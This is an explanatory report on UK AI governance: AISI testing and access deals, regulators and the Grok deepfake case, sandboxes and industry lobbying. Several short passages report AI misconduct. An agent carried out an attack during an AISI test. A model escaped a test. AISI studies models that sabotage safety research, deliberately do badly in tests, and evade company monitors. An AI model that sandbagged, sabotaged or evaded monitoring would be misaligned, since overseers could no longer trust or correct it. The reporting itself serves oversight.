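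Since then AISI has required its teams to justify internet access for each test, and it has been adding monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. It ran Zero Energy with no internet access. It also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That review would be useful because no regulator checks AISI's safety practices.

The incident gave AISI evidence it could not have got from a puzzle. AISI built a new test of how often models carry out this kind of attack in simulations, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

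### Grants, software and alignment research

AISI also pays other people to do research. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, funds work on making AI systems behave as people intend, which is known as alignment. It has awarded more than £27 million, some of it from outside partners, to over 60 teams around the world. An earlier scheme offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on making society more resilient to AI, and chose 20 projects in 2025.

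AISI's best-known software is Inspect, a free toolkit for building and running tests of AI models, which it released in April 2024. Researchers in other countries use it, and AISI has since added tools for containing agents safely, analysing records of what they did and deciding when a test has run long enough. In June 2026 it published a playbook based on its own systems to help other organisations build similar ones. Sharing its tools probably gives AISI more influence than one would expect from its budget, because results from different laboratories are much easier to compare when everybody uses the same tools.

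AISI's own researchers study whether models have aims or habits that their developers did not intend, such as sabotaging safety research or deliberately doing badly in a test. They also study how to limit the damage if models do, which is usually known as control. Very few outsiders get to attack the internal systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor their own models, but an AISI team did so in 2026, looking for ways a misbehaving model could avoid notice.

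### Why do companies let AISI in?

They do so because they have agreed to. How much AISI depends on that agreement varies with what it wants to test:

| What AISI wants to test | Does it need the company's consent? |
|---|---|
| A model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro | No, since anyone can download it |
| A closed model after release, with its normal safeguards | Only as much as any other customer |
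| A closed model with its safeguards off | Yes |
| A closed model before release | Yes |
| A company's internal monitoring systems | Yes |

The tests in the last three rows are the most useful for preventing harm. The company has time to fix any problems found before the public can use the model, and the government learns what a criminal might be able to do if the safeguards failed.

The agreement began with political promises. Before the Bletchley summit, the government used *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* to ask frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. At the summit, several companies committed to letting governments evaluate their models. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies on how they would handle severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, according to METR's *Common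 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, but eight had not, and AISI could not make them.

AISI has since agreed closer arrangements with individual companies, including memoranda of understanding. In return, a company gets a free test by specialists who know things about national security that it may not, and it can tell customers and politicians that a government has examined its model. By cooperating, the company also gives ministers less reason to pass a law.

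A company can still change its mind about giving AISI access to its models. Narayan told MPs in October that the government had worked with the companies and the US government in the previous few weeks to "retain access" for AISI to models before release. The talks ran from a meeting of leading developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. This effort suggests that ministers were not sure of keeping access. Narayan did not say what had put it in doubt or what, if anything, the companies asked for.

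AISI does not appear to publish a list of which models it received, when and in what form, so it is hard to know how often a company has handed over a model late or not at all. A missing evaluation could mean that the company refused, that AISI was busy, or that AISI tested the model and kept the results private. Even when AISI gets access, it can have little time for testing. It tested Zero Energy for four days, which left OpenAI less than a week before launch to deal with any problems AISI found, although it may have run other tests earlier. A company racing its competitors has an obvious reason not to allow much longer.

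### How does AISI work with the United States?

AISI's closest foreign partner is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Later that year they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American models on cyber abilities.

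The relationship between the UK and US institutes continued after the US changed president and both institutes changed their names. In autumn 2025 the two governments committed to work together on standards for measuring AI models and on understanding the most advanced ones. Both administrations seem comfortable with the words "standards" and "security", which may help to explain why each institute now has one of them in its name.

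AISI needs this relationship more than CAISI does. The companies whose models AISI most wants to see are American, except for Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner. If the US government asked them to show new models only to American officials, AISI could lose its early access even if the companies were willing to continue. That is probably why Narayan's autumn talks included the US government as well as the companies.

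AISI also has agreements with other governments, including Germany, Australia, Canada and France, and belongs to an international network whose members compare testing methods. These partnerships are useful for science, but none of those governments can give AISI access to an American company's unreleased model.

### Where do the findings go?

**Advice to ministers.** The director's job includes giving ministers and senior officials "clear, timely and authoritative advice" on what AI developments mean for security and policy. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office put it in the same department as the AI Taskforce. Most of its advice is private, so it is difficult to trace a particular decision to a particular test. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said only that the findings would "inform policy decisions". One of the clearer cases of AISI's influence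 is the planning for incidents involving AI agents, which ministers announced in October. It came within months of AISI's own incident, and AISI is helping to write the plans. When he announced the planning, Narayan also told MPs that the government was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control over AI systems.

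AISI tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and they decide what to do. AISI says it has brought about concrete safety improvements. Jailbreaks now take longer to find, which is consistent with that claim, but companies were working on the problem anyway, so AISI's effect is hard to isolate. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, and with extra checks on customers who want fewer restrictions on cyber work. OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level in its safety rules, and AISI's results supported that rating. But nothing OpenAI or AISI has published makes clear whether the safeguards would have been weaker without AISI.

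**Sharing results with the NCSC** is the quickest route from a test to practical advice. The NCSC helped AISI design Zero Energy, and on the day the results came out it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to a summary in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), organisations should expose less of their systems to the internet and fix known weaknesses within hours. The NCSC's advice reaches many organisations that would never read an evaluation of an AI model.

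On 12 October AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the problems frontier AI developers are starting to face, the technical practices they most urgently need, and how AISI would work with industry and others to develop those practices. Narayan had announced it that morning in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), and said AISI would play a significant part in shaping technical standards. Britain also plans to make AI a central subject of its G20 presidency in 2027, which gives it a chance to promote these standards abroad.

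A standard of this kind is voluntary at first. It can gain force later, when a government department puts it into a contract, an insurer asks about it, or Parliament writes it into law. It also makes companies easier to criticise, because "you did not follow the agreed practice" is a more specific complaint than "you were careless". Such standards may prove to be the most lasting way for a body without legal powers to influence companies. It will take years to tell, and at present the paper is only AISI's opening view.

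### Can a body that depends on goodwill do a regulator's job?

A regulator finds out what companies are doing, decides whether it is acceptable and makes them stop if it isn't. AISI does the first of these, where companies allow it. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, but it cannot delay the launch, order a recall or impose a fine. The government doesn't claim that AISI has these powers, so it would be unfair to call it a failed regulator.

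Depending on companies' goodwill may also compromise AISI's testing, which would be more worrying. Because AISI always needs the next model from the same few companies, it might soften a conclusion, delay publishing it until after a launch, or avoid a test that a company would dislike, and outsiders would have no way of knowing. It also recruits from these companies. Leung used to lead a team at OpenAI, and several of AISI's senior scientists have worked there or at Google DeepMind. AISI could not easily avoid hiring people with that experience, because they are the ones who know how to test frontier models.

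AISI's public record gives some reassurance, because in at least one case it embarrassed a company and kept its access. It named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its account of the July incident, and in September it published the unflattering comparison between GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI still gave AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before release in November.

This is only moderately strong evidence, though, because a finding that a model is extremely capable is not entirely bad publicity, and OpenAI had reached the same conclusion about GPT-6.2 Astra itself. A much harder test would be a case where AISI told a company that its safeguards were too weak for a launch and the company disagreed. There does not seem to be a public example of this, perhaps because it has never happened or because both sides kept it quiet.

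AISI could become less dependent on the companies without becoming a regulator. Britain already separates investigation from enforcement in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand evidence after a crash but can only recommend changes, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. A similar arrangement for AI would give AISI a legal right to access models and leave decisions about them to another body.

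Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the government creates a regulator, according to a Guardian report cited in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026). People outside the government can't easily judge how likely this is, because the companies do not appear to have said publicly what would make them withdraw access.

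## Which regulators already apply the law to AI?

Six regulators do most of the work of applying existing law to AI, each within its own subject.

| Regulator | Main law it applies to AI | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commission | UK GDPR (the British version of the EU's data protection regulation) and Data Protection Act 2018 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
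| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | No upper limit |
| Bank of England, through its Prudential Regulation Authority | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | No upper limit |
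| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Unlimited fine and six months in prison, after a conviction |

### Data protection and automated decisions

The Information Commission has the widest reach of the six, because most AI systems that deal with people use personal data. It can demand information from companies, inspect how they handle data, order them to change their practices and fine them. Until 30 September 2026 it was the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and one person, the Commissioner, held all its legal powers. A board now holds the same powers, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

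In June an independent investigation upheld multiple allegations about the conduct of the regulator's last Commissioner, and he resigned. The new body started work with an interim chief executive and no permanent chair. On 26 November the culture secretary appointed a barrister, Karon Monaghan, to review its culture and governance, Nandy (2026) told Parliament in *Launch of the Independent Review of Culture, Accountability and Governance*. The review will also look at the regulator's relationship with Nandy's department.

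The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which created the new board, also relaxed the rules on automated decisions. Suppose an employer lets software reject job applicants and nobody looks at the results. Under the old rules, the employer could do this only if the decision was necessary for a contract, another law authorised it, or the applicant had explicitly agreed. Since 5 February 2026 it can rely on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, as long as it:

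- tells applicants about the decision
- lets them put their side
- has a person look at the decision if they ask
- lets them contest the outcome

Rules close to the old ones still apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Both sets of rules cover only decisions that seriously affect someone and involve no "meaningful" human input. Ministers can use secondary legislation to define "meaningful", which could determine whether the rules apply to an employer whose manager approves 200 rejections in ten minutes.

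The change shifts some of the work from employers to applicants. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't ask for a person to review the decision, so the new rules depend heavily on employers telling people. In June 2025 the ICO committed to writing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which should give more detail on how employers can do this. In Parliament the Act was better known for a long fight over copyright amendments.

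### Online safety

Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act against social media, search and pornography services. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that if a user posts an AI-generated image, the platform has the same duties as if a person had drawn it.

Ofcom has already used the Act against AI services. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech, which ran a site for digitally undressing people in photographs, £50,000 for having no proper age checks. It has since opened an investigation into the age checks of Novi, an AI companion service. Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including 100,000 to 300,000 in Britain, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

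Ofcom has collected only a small share of the fines it has imposed under the Online Safety Act. By October 2026 it had issued 31 fines to 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and they had paid £135,000 between them. These figures come from Griffiths (2026), *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Most of the early cases involved small foreign services with no British assets to seize, and some had set up their companies in ways that make them hard to pursue. Ofcom expects larger companies to pay, but it has had little chance to test this so far.

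In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a site, or to make internet providers block it. It cannot do this just because a company has not paid a fine. It also has to show that the breach is continuing, so a site can avoid an order by blocking British visitors when Ofcom is about to act and letting them back later. Griffiths suggested removing both limits. He also suggested that the committee consider letting Ofcom order urgent temporary action without going to court, because the court process is slow.

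### Competition, finance and medicine

The CMA looks at whether a few companies control a market and whether businesses mislead consumers. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court, so it could fine a company that lied about what its AI product could do. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the CMA to set rules for how Google behaves. The decision covered the AI-written summaries that appear above search results but not Google's Gemini assistant.

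The FCA regulates how financial firms treat their customers. It has not written special rules for AI and relies on general duties, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. In late 2025 it began AI Live Testing, in which firms including NatWest and Monzo try out AI systems with help from its staff. The Bank of England focuses more on whether a bank could fail or a market could stop working. It expects banks to test and control any model they rely on for important decisions, whether or not the model uses AI.

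Responsibility for software errors is also clearer in finance than elsewhere. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, senior managers are personally accountable for the parts of the firm they run, including the AI those parts use. The government now plans to halve the regime's overall burden on firms while keeping the focus on the most senior people, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). That may be sensible for banking in general, but it would be a pity to weaken one of the few regimes that hold a named person responsible for an AI system.

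Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as spotting cancer in a scan. The MHRA can require evidence that it is safe and take it off the market if it isn't. In October 2025 the agency chose seven products for the second round of its AI Airlock, a scheme for working out what evidence the makers of new kinds of AI device should have to provide. A general-purpose chatbot is harder for the MHRA to regulate because its maker can say it is not for medical use, even if thousands of people ask it about their symptoms.

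### How do the regulators work together?

The CMA, ICO and Ofcom set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020, and the FCA joined the following year. DRCF staff help the four regulators share research, train specialists and avoid giving companies contradictory instructions. From 2024 to 2025 the forum ran a pilot in which a business could put one question to all four and get a joint informal answer. The Bank of England and the MHRA are not members.

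The DRCF has no powers of its own. If a company may have broken two laws enforced by different regulators, the forum can help them coordinate, but each regulator still has to open its own investigation, gather evidence for its own legal test and reach its own decision. If no member has the power to deal with a problem, the forum cannot give them that power.

### What happened in the Grok case?

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is available as a standalone service and inside X, Musk's social media platform. In late 2025 users found that it would edit photographs of real women and children to remove their clothes, and the results spread widely on X, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*.

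Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. X then said it had taken steps to stop its Grok account from creating intimate images of people. In an update on 15 January, Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the investigation open. On 3 February the ICO opened investigations into X and xAI to find out whether they had used people's data lawfully and built suitable safeguards into Grok (ICO, 2026).

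Three criminal offences were relevant to the people who used Grok in this way:

- **Having an indecent image of a child** was already a crime, whether the image was real or artificial.
- **Sharing an intimate image of somebody without their consent**, or threatening to share one, was also a crime already, and covered AI-generated images.
- **Creating an intimate image of an adult without consent**, or asking for one, became a crime on 6 February 2026. Parliament had passed this offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act eight months earlier, as SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) noted, but ministers had not yet brought it into force.

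A person who made a fake image of a colleague in January and kept it to himself therefore probably committed none of these offences. Wiggin's *Grok controversy* lists bringing the third offence into force among the government's responses to the scandal. Ministers could do that quickly because Parliament had already passed the legislation.

**The gap in the Online Safety Act.** Ofcom could investigate how the images spread on X, because X is a social media service. It could not investigate the standalone Grok for creating illegal images. In its update of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act does not cover a chatbot at all if it:

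- only lets people interact with the chatbot and not with other users
- does not search several websites or databases for its answers
- cannot generate pornography

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot produces. Images made in a private conversation usually fall outside the duties on illegal content unless the chatbot finds them through a search or users can share them with each other. If the images are pornographic, the service must check users' ages, which helps protect children from seeing them but does not protect the women they depict. Ofcom said it was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks, but does not appear to have announced an investigation since.

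Both investigations were still open at the last public update. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties*, 2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a problem not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case for now without deciding whether X had broken the law.

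If Ofcom thinks X failed in its remaining duties, it must publish a provisional decision and let X respond before reaching a final one. By October it had reached neither decision, but it promised a further update before the end of the year. The data protection investigation has produced no published findings, although Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* had described it as arguably the more straightforward of the two because the legal questions were familiar.

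Canada's privacy commissioner moved faster, reporting in June that Grok's deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because the commissioner cannot fine a company under that law and so has less reason to expect a long court battle. Ofcom has argued that a fair process makes a decision hold up. Still, by the autumn, a woman whose picture circulated in January had not learned whether either company broke the law.

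### What did Parliament change afterwards?

The Crime and Policing Act 2026, passed in April, dealt with image generators as well as the people who use them. The Act made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimised to produce child sexual abuse images. A second offence covers making or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. Goldsmith and Wood pointed out that companies can commit both offences. The Act also extended an existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover advice on producing artificial abuse images.

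It is less clear whether the second offence would apply to Grok. It covers something made or supplied "for use as" a generator of fake intimate images, which describes Itai Tech's website well. xAI could argue it supplied Grok for writing, research and ordinary pictures, and that a minority of users abused it. A court might not accept this from a company that knew about the abuse and did nothing, but no prosecutor appears to have tested this argument.

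The Act made creating or requesting a fake intimate image a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms must therefore try to stop these images from appearing, as well as remove them when somebody complains. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

Parliament left it to ministers to close the gap for standalone chatbots, using the section 248 power. Until they use it, Ofcom would have much the same difficulty if another company launched an image generator like Grok. The police might be able to act under the new offences, but Ofcom has the specialist staff and can demand technical information from a company without accusing it of a crime.

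### What are regulatory sandboxes?

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which businesses test a new product for a limited time. The AI Airlock and AI Live Testing are mild versions, because companies get advice but still have to obey the usual rules. The government wants to go further with its Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let it suspend or change a law for the businesses in a trial and make the change permanent if the trial went well.

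*Regulatory sandboxes*, a government guide from July, describes how the government would identify a law that hinders a new product and pass secondary legislation to relax it for a trial.

The AI Growth Lab, a planned sandbox, would bring several regulators together to test AI products that fall under more than one of them. Businesses would apply to join, agree on safeguards, and test their products in the real market while officials monitored the results. Officials could pause or stop a trial if risks emerged. *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) promises "clear responsibilities and protections set out upfront" but does not specify who would compensate a patient or customer harmed by a product that was legal only because of the trial.

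Medicine shows why ministers want the powers. The Prime Minister's Office says that nearly 750,000 scans in the past year waited more than four weeks for a specialist's report, and that demand is growing faster than the number of radiologists. AI could help read the scans, but the MHRA's existing fast-track schemes can only be as flexible as current legislation allows.

The bill would also strengthen the duty on some regulators to consider economic growth, and let ministers give them "strategic steers" on what growth means in their field. The government's list of examples includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency, but none of the six regulators in the table above. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Chris Carr (2026), who spent three years developing proposals for a more ambitious bill, thought that one of the current bill's two main parts probably did not go far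 enough and that the other would do more harm than good.

The powers are still a proposal. The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, announced the bill in May 2026. In July the government wrote that it "will seek" the powers, and in September HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) still described what they "will" do. The government does not appear to have introduced the bill in Parliament by September, so a company planning a product launch should assume that the ordinary rules apply.

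### Is existing law enough?

The Grok case gives some support to people who think existing law is enough. Most of the worst behaviour was already illegal, two regulators had the power to investigate, and X changed Grok within days of Ofcom opening its case. A general AI law might not have helped much. The European Union already had one, but Goldsmith and Wood reported that its legislators still had to agree in May 2026 to add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

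Existing law works less well for general-purpose models, which have no single use and often come from foreign companies. In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, many of which concern what happens before a model is released. No regulator can routinely demand safety evidence before a release, require a company to report that a model escaped from a test, or block the launch of a dangerous model. Sector regulators are badly placed to do this because an unreleased model is not yet used in any sector. An amendment to the cyber security bill in October would let the government inspect AI companies and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

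The other main complaint is that developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. Data protection law is a partial exception. The Grok investigation covers how xAI developed the system as well as how people used it, so it could show how far a regulator can hold developers responsible. But the investigation is limited to the use of personal data, and a model can be dangerous without misusing personal data.

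Limited redress may be the problem that matters most to ordinary people. When a regulator fines a company, the money does not go to the person the company harmed. Bank customers can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can award compensation. A job applicant who suspects that software discriminated against her has to persuade the employer to reconsider, complain to a regulator that cannot award compensation, or bring a legal claim. To win that claim, she may need to know how the software works, which even the employer might not know.

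Regulators need money and skilled staff to use their powers over AI. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, said in 2024 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2016. That budget has to cover every kind of discrimination, and is about a quarter of what AISI has for AI alone. Larger regulators have more money but compete with technology companies for the same specialists. The DRCF can share some of that expertise among its members, which probably helps, but the Commission is not a member.

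Reforming regulators is another possible answer, besides more money. Kingman and Vadera (2026), in *Taming Leviathan*, argue that Britain has too much regulation and that its regulators should be smaller, more capable and more effective. They cite survey figures showing that the smallest firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized ones. For AI, making regulators more capable seems most urgent. A regulator that cannot tell whether a hiring system is biased is likely either to miss the problem or to demand a lot of paperwork from everyone.

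The government has accepted that existing law and regulators are not enough in at least one field. Its Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition, with a single independent body to oversee it. Police forces had been relying on a mixture of data protection, human rights and equality law. Britain still regulates most other uses of AI in roughly this way.

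## How do AI companies and trade bodies influence policy in London?

Frontier AI companies have unreleased models for AISI to test, money for data centres, and software for public services, all of which ministers want. Most of these companies now employ people in London to deal with the government.

### What do the companies have in London?

| Company | Staff | Announced growth |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2,000 in the UK | Google is moving teams into a new 11-storey building in King's Cross |
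| OpenAI | About 200 in London | An office for up to 544 people, due to open in 2027 |
| Anthropic | More than 200 in London | An office for up to 800 people |
| Microsoft | About 6,000 in the UK, mostly outside AI research | £22 billion of investment in Britain by 2028 |

Most of these figures date from the first half of 2026, and the companies have probably hired more people since. Meta also has offices in King's Cross, a short journey from Whitehall.

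Google DeepMind does much more research in Britain than its two main rivals. When OpenAI announced in February that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States, it had only about 30 researchers in the city (City AM, *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*). Its other London staff work in areas including sales, policy and communications (Tech.eu, *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office*, 2026). Anthropic also has policy staff in London. Companies don't usually publish the size of their policy teams, but a team doesn't need to be large if the same few officials handle most decisions about frontier models.

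AI companies signed for 565,000 square feet of London offices in the first four months of 2026, compared with 211,000 in all of 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*). Taking an office commits a company to staying for a while, although space for 800 people does not guarantee 800 jobs.

The government helped bring about Anthropic's London expansion. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reported that British officials had pushed to attract the company after it fell out with the US government. Officials were courting a company whose models AISI tests and whose products the government buys. AISI also has to compete with AI companies' London offices for researchers.

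### What have the companies asked for?

Their requests differ more than the phrase "the AI industry" suggests.

OpenAI wants cheaper energy and fewer obstacles to building data centres. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens London office with room for over 500 employees* reported that in April 2026 the company paused Stargate UK, its main British data centre project, because of high energy costs and regulatory hurdles. The pause puts more pressure on ministers than a consultation response would, because they had already announced the project as a success.

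In a September 2024 policy paper, Google asked for more public computing power for research and for copyright rules that would make it easier to train AI in Britain. OpenAI has also lobbied on copyright.

Microsoft's biggest dispute with a British regulator was over its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, which the CMA blocked in April 2023, partly to protect competition in cloud gaming. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said publicly that the decision had shaken confidence in Britain as a place to do business. The CMA approved a restructured deal six months later, after Microsoft gave up some of the cloud gaming rights.

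Meta planned to train its AI on British adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. It paused the plan in June 2024 after the ICO raised concerns, and went ahead that September after making it easier for users to object. The ICO said it had not formally approved the plan and would keep monitoring it. Companies probably exert much of their influence on regulators this way, by adjusting their plans until the regulator stops objecting.

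In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies and countries plan a coordinated slowdown in AI development, according to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026). The proposal was not specific to Britain. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, criticised the idea and said each company should hold back its own products until they are safe. Ministers who ask the industry whether AI is moving too fast will therefore get contradictory answers. The companies also disagree on whether testing before release should be compulsory.

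### What do the memoranda of understanding promise?

The government has signed memoranda with all three of the leading frontier AI companies in London. Each covers much more than safety.

| Company and date | What the two sides said they would do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Explore using its model Claude in public services; study AI's effects on the economy; work with AISI | In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build a trial assistant for jobseekers on its website, GOV.UK |
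| OpenAI, July 2025 | Look for uses in areas such as justice and education; explore investment in data centres; share technical information with AISI | The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT for about 2,500 staff; OpenAI announced Stargate UK and then paused it |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Open an automated materials science laboratory in 2026; give British scientists priority access to research tools; do safety research with AISI | AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon by October 2026 |

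None of the three memoranda is legally binding. Many of the promises are to "explore" something, which a company can do without spending much money, and the government mostly offers its officials' time and attention. Google DeepMind's promise of a laboratory is one of the easier ones to check, because it has a purpose and a date. The last column shows what happened afterwards, but the memoranda may not have caused it, and the Ministry of Justice, for example, might have bought ChatGPT anyway.

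A memorandum also doesn't commit the government to buying anything. If the government decides to buy, it signs a separate contract that can bind the company on price, data protection and reliability. That contract sets out what the company must do for the government.

The memoranda do not seem to have secured AISI's access to new models. All three were in place by the end of 2025, yet ministers were still negotiating in autumn 2026 to keep that access.

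Working with Anthropic also puts the government in an awkward position. Anthropic writes that the safeguards it develops with AISI inform how the public sector uses Claude. That is good for anyone who relies on a government chatbot. But the government is now Anthropic's customer, tests its models and may one day regulate it. An official who has spent a year preparing a Claude service for launch will not want to hear that Claude has a serious fault.

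### How do companies reach the people who decide?

**Meetings with ministers** are the most obvious way for companies and trade bodies to influence policy. Departments publish lists of these meetings, usually every three months, with the date, the organisation and a brief purpose, typically no more detailed than "To discuss AI". The lists do not show what a company asked for or how the minister answered.

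Counting these meetings shows roughly who has access, but an hour alone with the Prime Minister and a round table with 20 other companies each count as one meeting. Counting has also become harder since July, because AI meetings that used to appear in DSIT's list can now appear in the lists of three departments.

Senior officials also matter because they write much of the advice that ministers act on. WIG, a membership body that brings business and the civil service together, runs an invitation-only forum for chief executives and permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments. WIG's *AI growth and investment opportunities in the UK* describes the forum as a place for "candid dialogue". People are more candid in private, but a charity or small company that isn't invited can't hear what is said or respond to it.

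**Consultations** are much more open. The government publishes a proposal, anybody can respond, and officials publish a summary of the responses and explain what they decided. This gives a campaign group the same formal right to comment as Google. But large companies can pay people to answer every consultation, draft legal text and follow up with officials. They also often know what is coming because officials have already discussed it with them.

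**Investment announcements** give a company political goodwill before it has built anything. During President Trump's state visit in September 2025, the two governments announced a £31 billion technology deal as part of £150 billion of investment from American companies (Hagopian, 2025, *Trump's tech billionaire cohort and their royal welcome*). The heads of Nvidia, OpenAI and Apple attended the King's banquet. One of the projects was Stargate UK, which OpenAI paused seven months later. The company may have had good commercial reasons, and it was still talking to its British partner, Nscale. But ministers had already taken credit for the project, and by April they needed OpenAI's help to avoid embarrassment.

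**Hiring former politicians** gives companies contacts and knowledge of how Whitehall works. Rishi Sunak became a senior adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time noted in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had driven the Bletchley Park summit and announced the creation of AISI. It agreed with the Cabinet Office that he had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors.

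Former ministers normally have to wait two years before lobbying the government for a new employer. Sunak left office in July 2024, so a two-year ban would have ended in July 2026. The committee could only advise, and the government abolished it the month Sunak's jobs became public. The Prime Minister's adviser on ministerial standards now handles these cases, and a former minister who seriously breaks the rules can be asked to repay severance pay.

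George Osborne, the Chancellor from 2010 to 2016, now runs OpenAI for Countries, which works with governments. He left office too long ago for the two-year rule to apply. Matt Clifford advised Starmer on AI and later took a job at Anthropic.

People also move from companies into government, as Jade Leung did. Those moves are easier to defend because AISI needs their experience, but someone who expects to return to the industry in two years may be reluctant to antagonise companies. That reluctance would be very hard to detect, and it would be unfair to assume it of any particular person.

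### Who has to disclose their lobbying?

Britain has a public register of lobbyists, but most people who lobby on AI do not have to be on it. The Transparency of Lobbying, Non-party Campaigning and Trade Union Administration Act 2014 covers consultants who are paid to contact ministers or permanent secretaries on a client's behalf, but not a company's own employees. If OpenAI hired a public affairs agency to write to the technology minister, the agency might have to register and name OpenAI as a client, whereas OpenAI's own head of policy could send the same letter without registering.

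The lists of ministerial meetings fill part of this gap. They would normally show that OpenAI met the minister, but they would not show the letter, a conversation with a middle-ranking official, or most contact with special advisers, the political staff ministers appoint. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethics in government, recommended that the lists include special advisers' meetings with lobbyists. It also recommended a single searchable database.

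Ireland requires much more disclosure than Britain. Its law covers companies that lobby through their own staff, and they must report three times a year whom they contacted, the subject, and the result they wanted. A similar register in Britain would let people compare a company's public statements on AI safety with its private requests to ministers.

### How did the AI Opportunities Action Plan become policy?

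The clearest example of an outsider shaping British AI policy is the plan that the government asked Clifford for. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, Starmer's new technology secretary, asked him to work out how Britain could get more economic benefit from AI. Clifford was chair of ARIA and had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He had also helped Sunak prepare for the Bletchley summit.

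The AI Opportunities Action Plan made 50 recommendations on 13 January 2025. The government said the same day that it would take all of them forward, so ministers must have decided before then. Officials had worked with Clifford on the plan, so he and the government had settled most of their differences before outsiders could comment.

| Recommendation | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Areas where data centres can get planning permission and power more easily | The government created AI growth zones, starting at Culham in Oxfordshire |
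| At least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030 | The government adopted the target |
| A unit to build up Britain's own stake in frontier AI | The government set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million |
| Continued support for AISI | AISI kept growing under a new name |
| More use of regulatory sandboxes | The government proposed the AI Growth Lab, but wants new powers to run it fully |
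| Copyright rules that make it easier to train AI | The creative industries fought them |

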